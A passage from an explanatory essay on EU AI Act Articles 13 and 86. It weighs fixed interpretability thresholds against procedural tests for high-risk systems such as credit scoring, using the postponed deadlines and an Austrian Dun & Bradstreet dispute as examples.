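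Article 13 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where relevant, include information that helps users explain its output. The article doesn't restrict the size or type of model.

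Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation of some decisions that affect them. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a system in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. There are exceptions, including for systems used in critical infrastructure, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

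The two articles therefore apply to different audiences. A bank's credit analysts might understand a model well enough for Article 13 while its customers need a separate explanation under Article 86.

Legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026. According to another law firm, Garrigues, the obligations now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. These are the current dates for Article 13. Article 86 had the same original date, but it is less certain that the postponement covers it, because it belongs to a different chapter of the Act from the obligations on developers.

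Before the delay, people in industry told Dhaini and colleagues that they found it hard to work out what the Act required of them. They asked for precise specifications to check their systems against.

### For and against a fixed line

A precise specification would make decisions predictable. If a regulator accepted only points scores with at most ten features, a bank would know before training a model whether it would be allowed. Two inspectors would reach the same verdict, and a developer whose model was rejected could see exactly why. Merry and colleagues similarly complain that nobody can audit "we know it when we see it."

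The Austrian case shows how vagueness can prolong a dispute, in this instance over a €10 phone contract. In October 2019, a court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer enough information, and that decision became final. The authority responsible for enforcing it then decided that the company had already done enough, so she had to go back to court. In February 2025, more than five years later, judges were still working out what the company had to tell her.

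A model that nobody understands can still meet a fixed standard for interpretability. If the rule allows linear models with at most five features, a bank could train a huge neural network, call its output "F1", and combine it with four ordinary features in a points score. The score would pass, although almost everything that matters would happen inside the network. A limit on tree depth has the same problem, since the huge loan tree has a depth of only 25.

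The regulator could close the first loophole by requiring each feature to have a meaning that people can state. But an inspector would have to judge whether "overall financial resilience score" is a meaning or just a label, so applying the rule would no longer be purely mechanical. A fixed line can also exclude models that people understand. For example, a ban on neural networks would cover ARC's 10-parameter network.

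Paperwork can also create false confidence. A few participants in the study by Hong and colleagues implied that including an explanation reassured others mainly as a sign of "due diligence". One warned that colleagues may trust a system because everyone around them does, and then build more systems on top of it.

Merry and colleagues would specify a procedure rather than a type or size of model. The developer would have to pass their test for a complete explanation, and the regulator could demand stronger evidence for more critical claims. A developer would find it harder to meet that demand with an unexplained F1 score. Merry and colleagues admit that writing and checking such explanations is slow and that no tools yet exist to make it easier, so they expect many people to use a simplified version. They also caution against accepting a model because someone has explained, say, 90% of it,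 since it is hard to know in advance which 90% matters most.

A regulator could combine the approaches by treating a fixed line as a presumption. Points scores with up to ten plainly named features might pass unless someone showed that their users misread them, and other models might fail unless the developer showed that the intended users could do a specified task with them. Most banks would then know whether their models were acceptable, and the regulator could reserve expensive tests with people for disputed models. The regulator would still have to choose the users, the task and the acceptable error rate.
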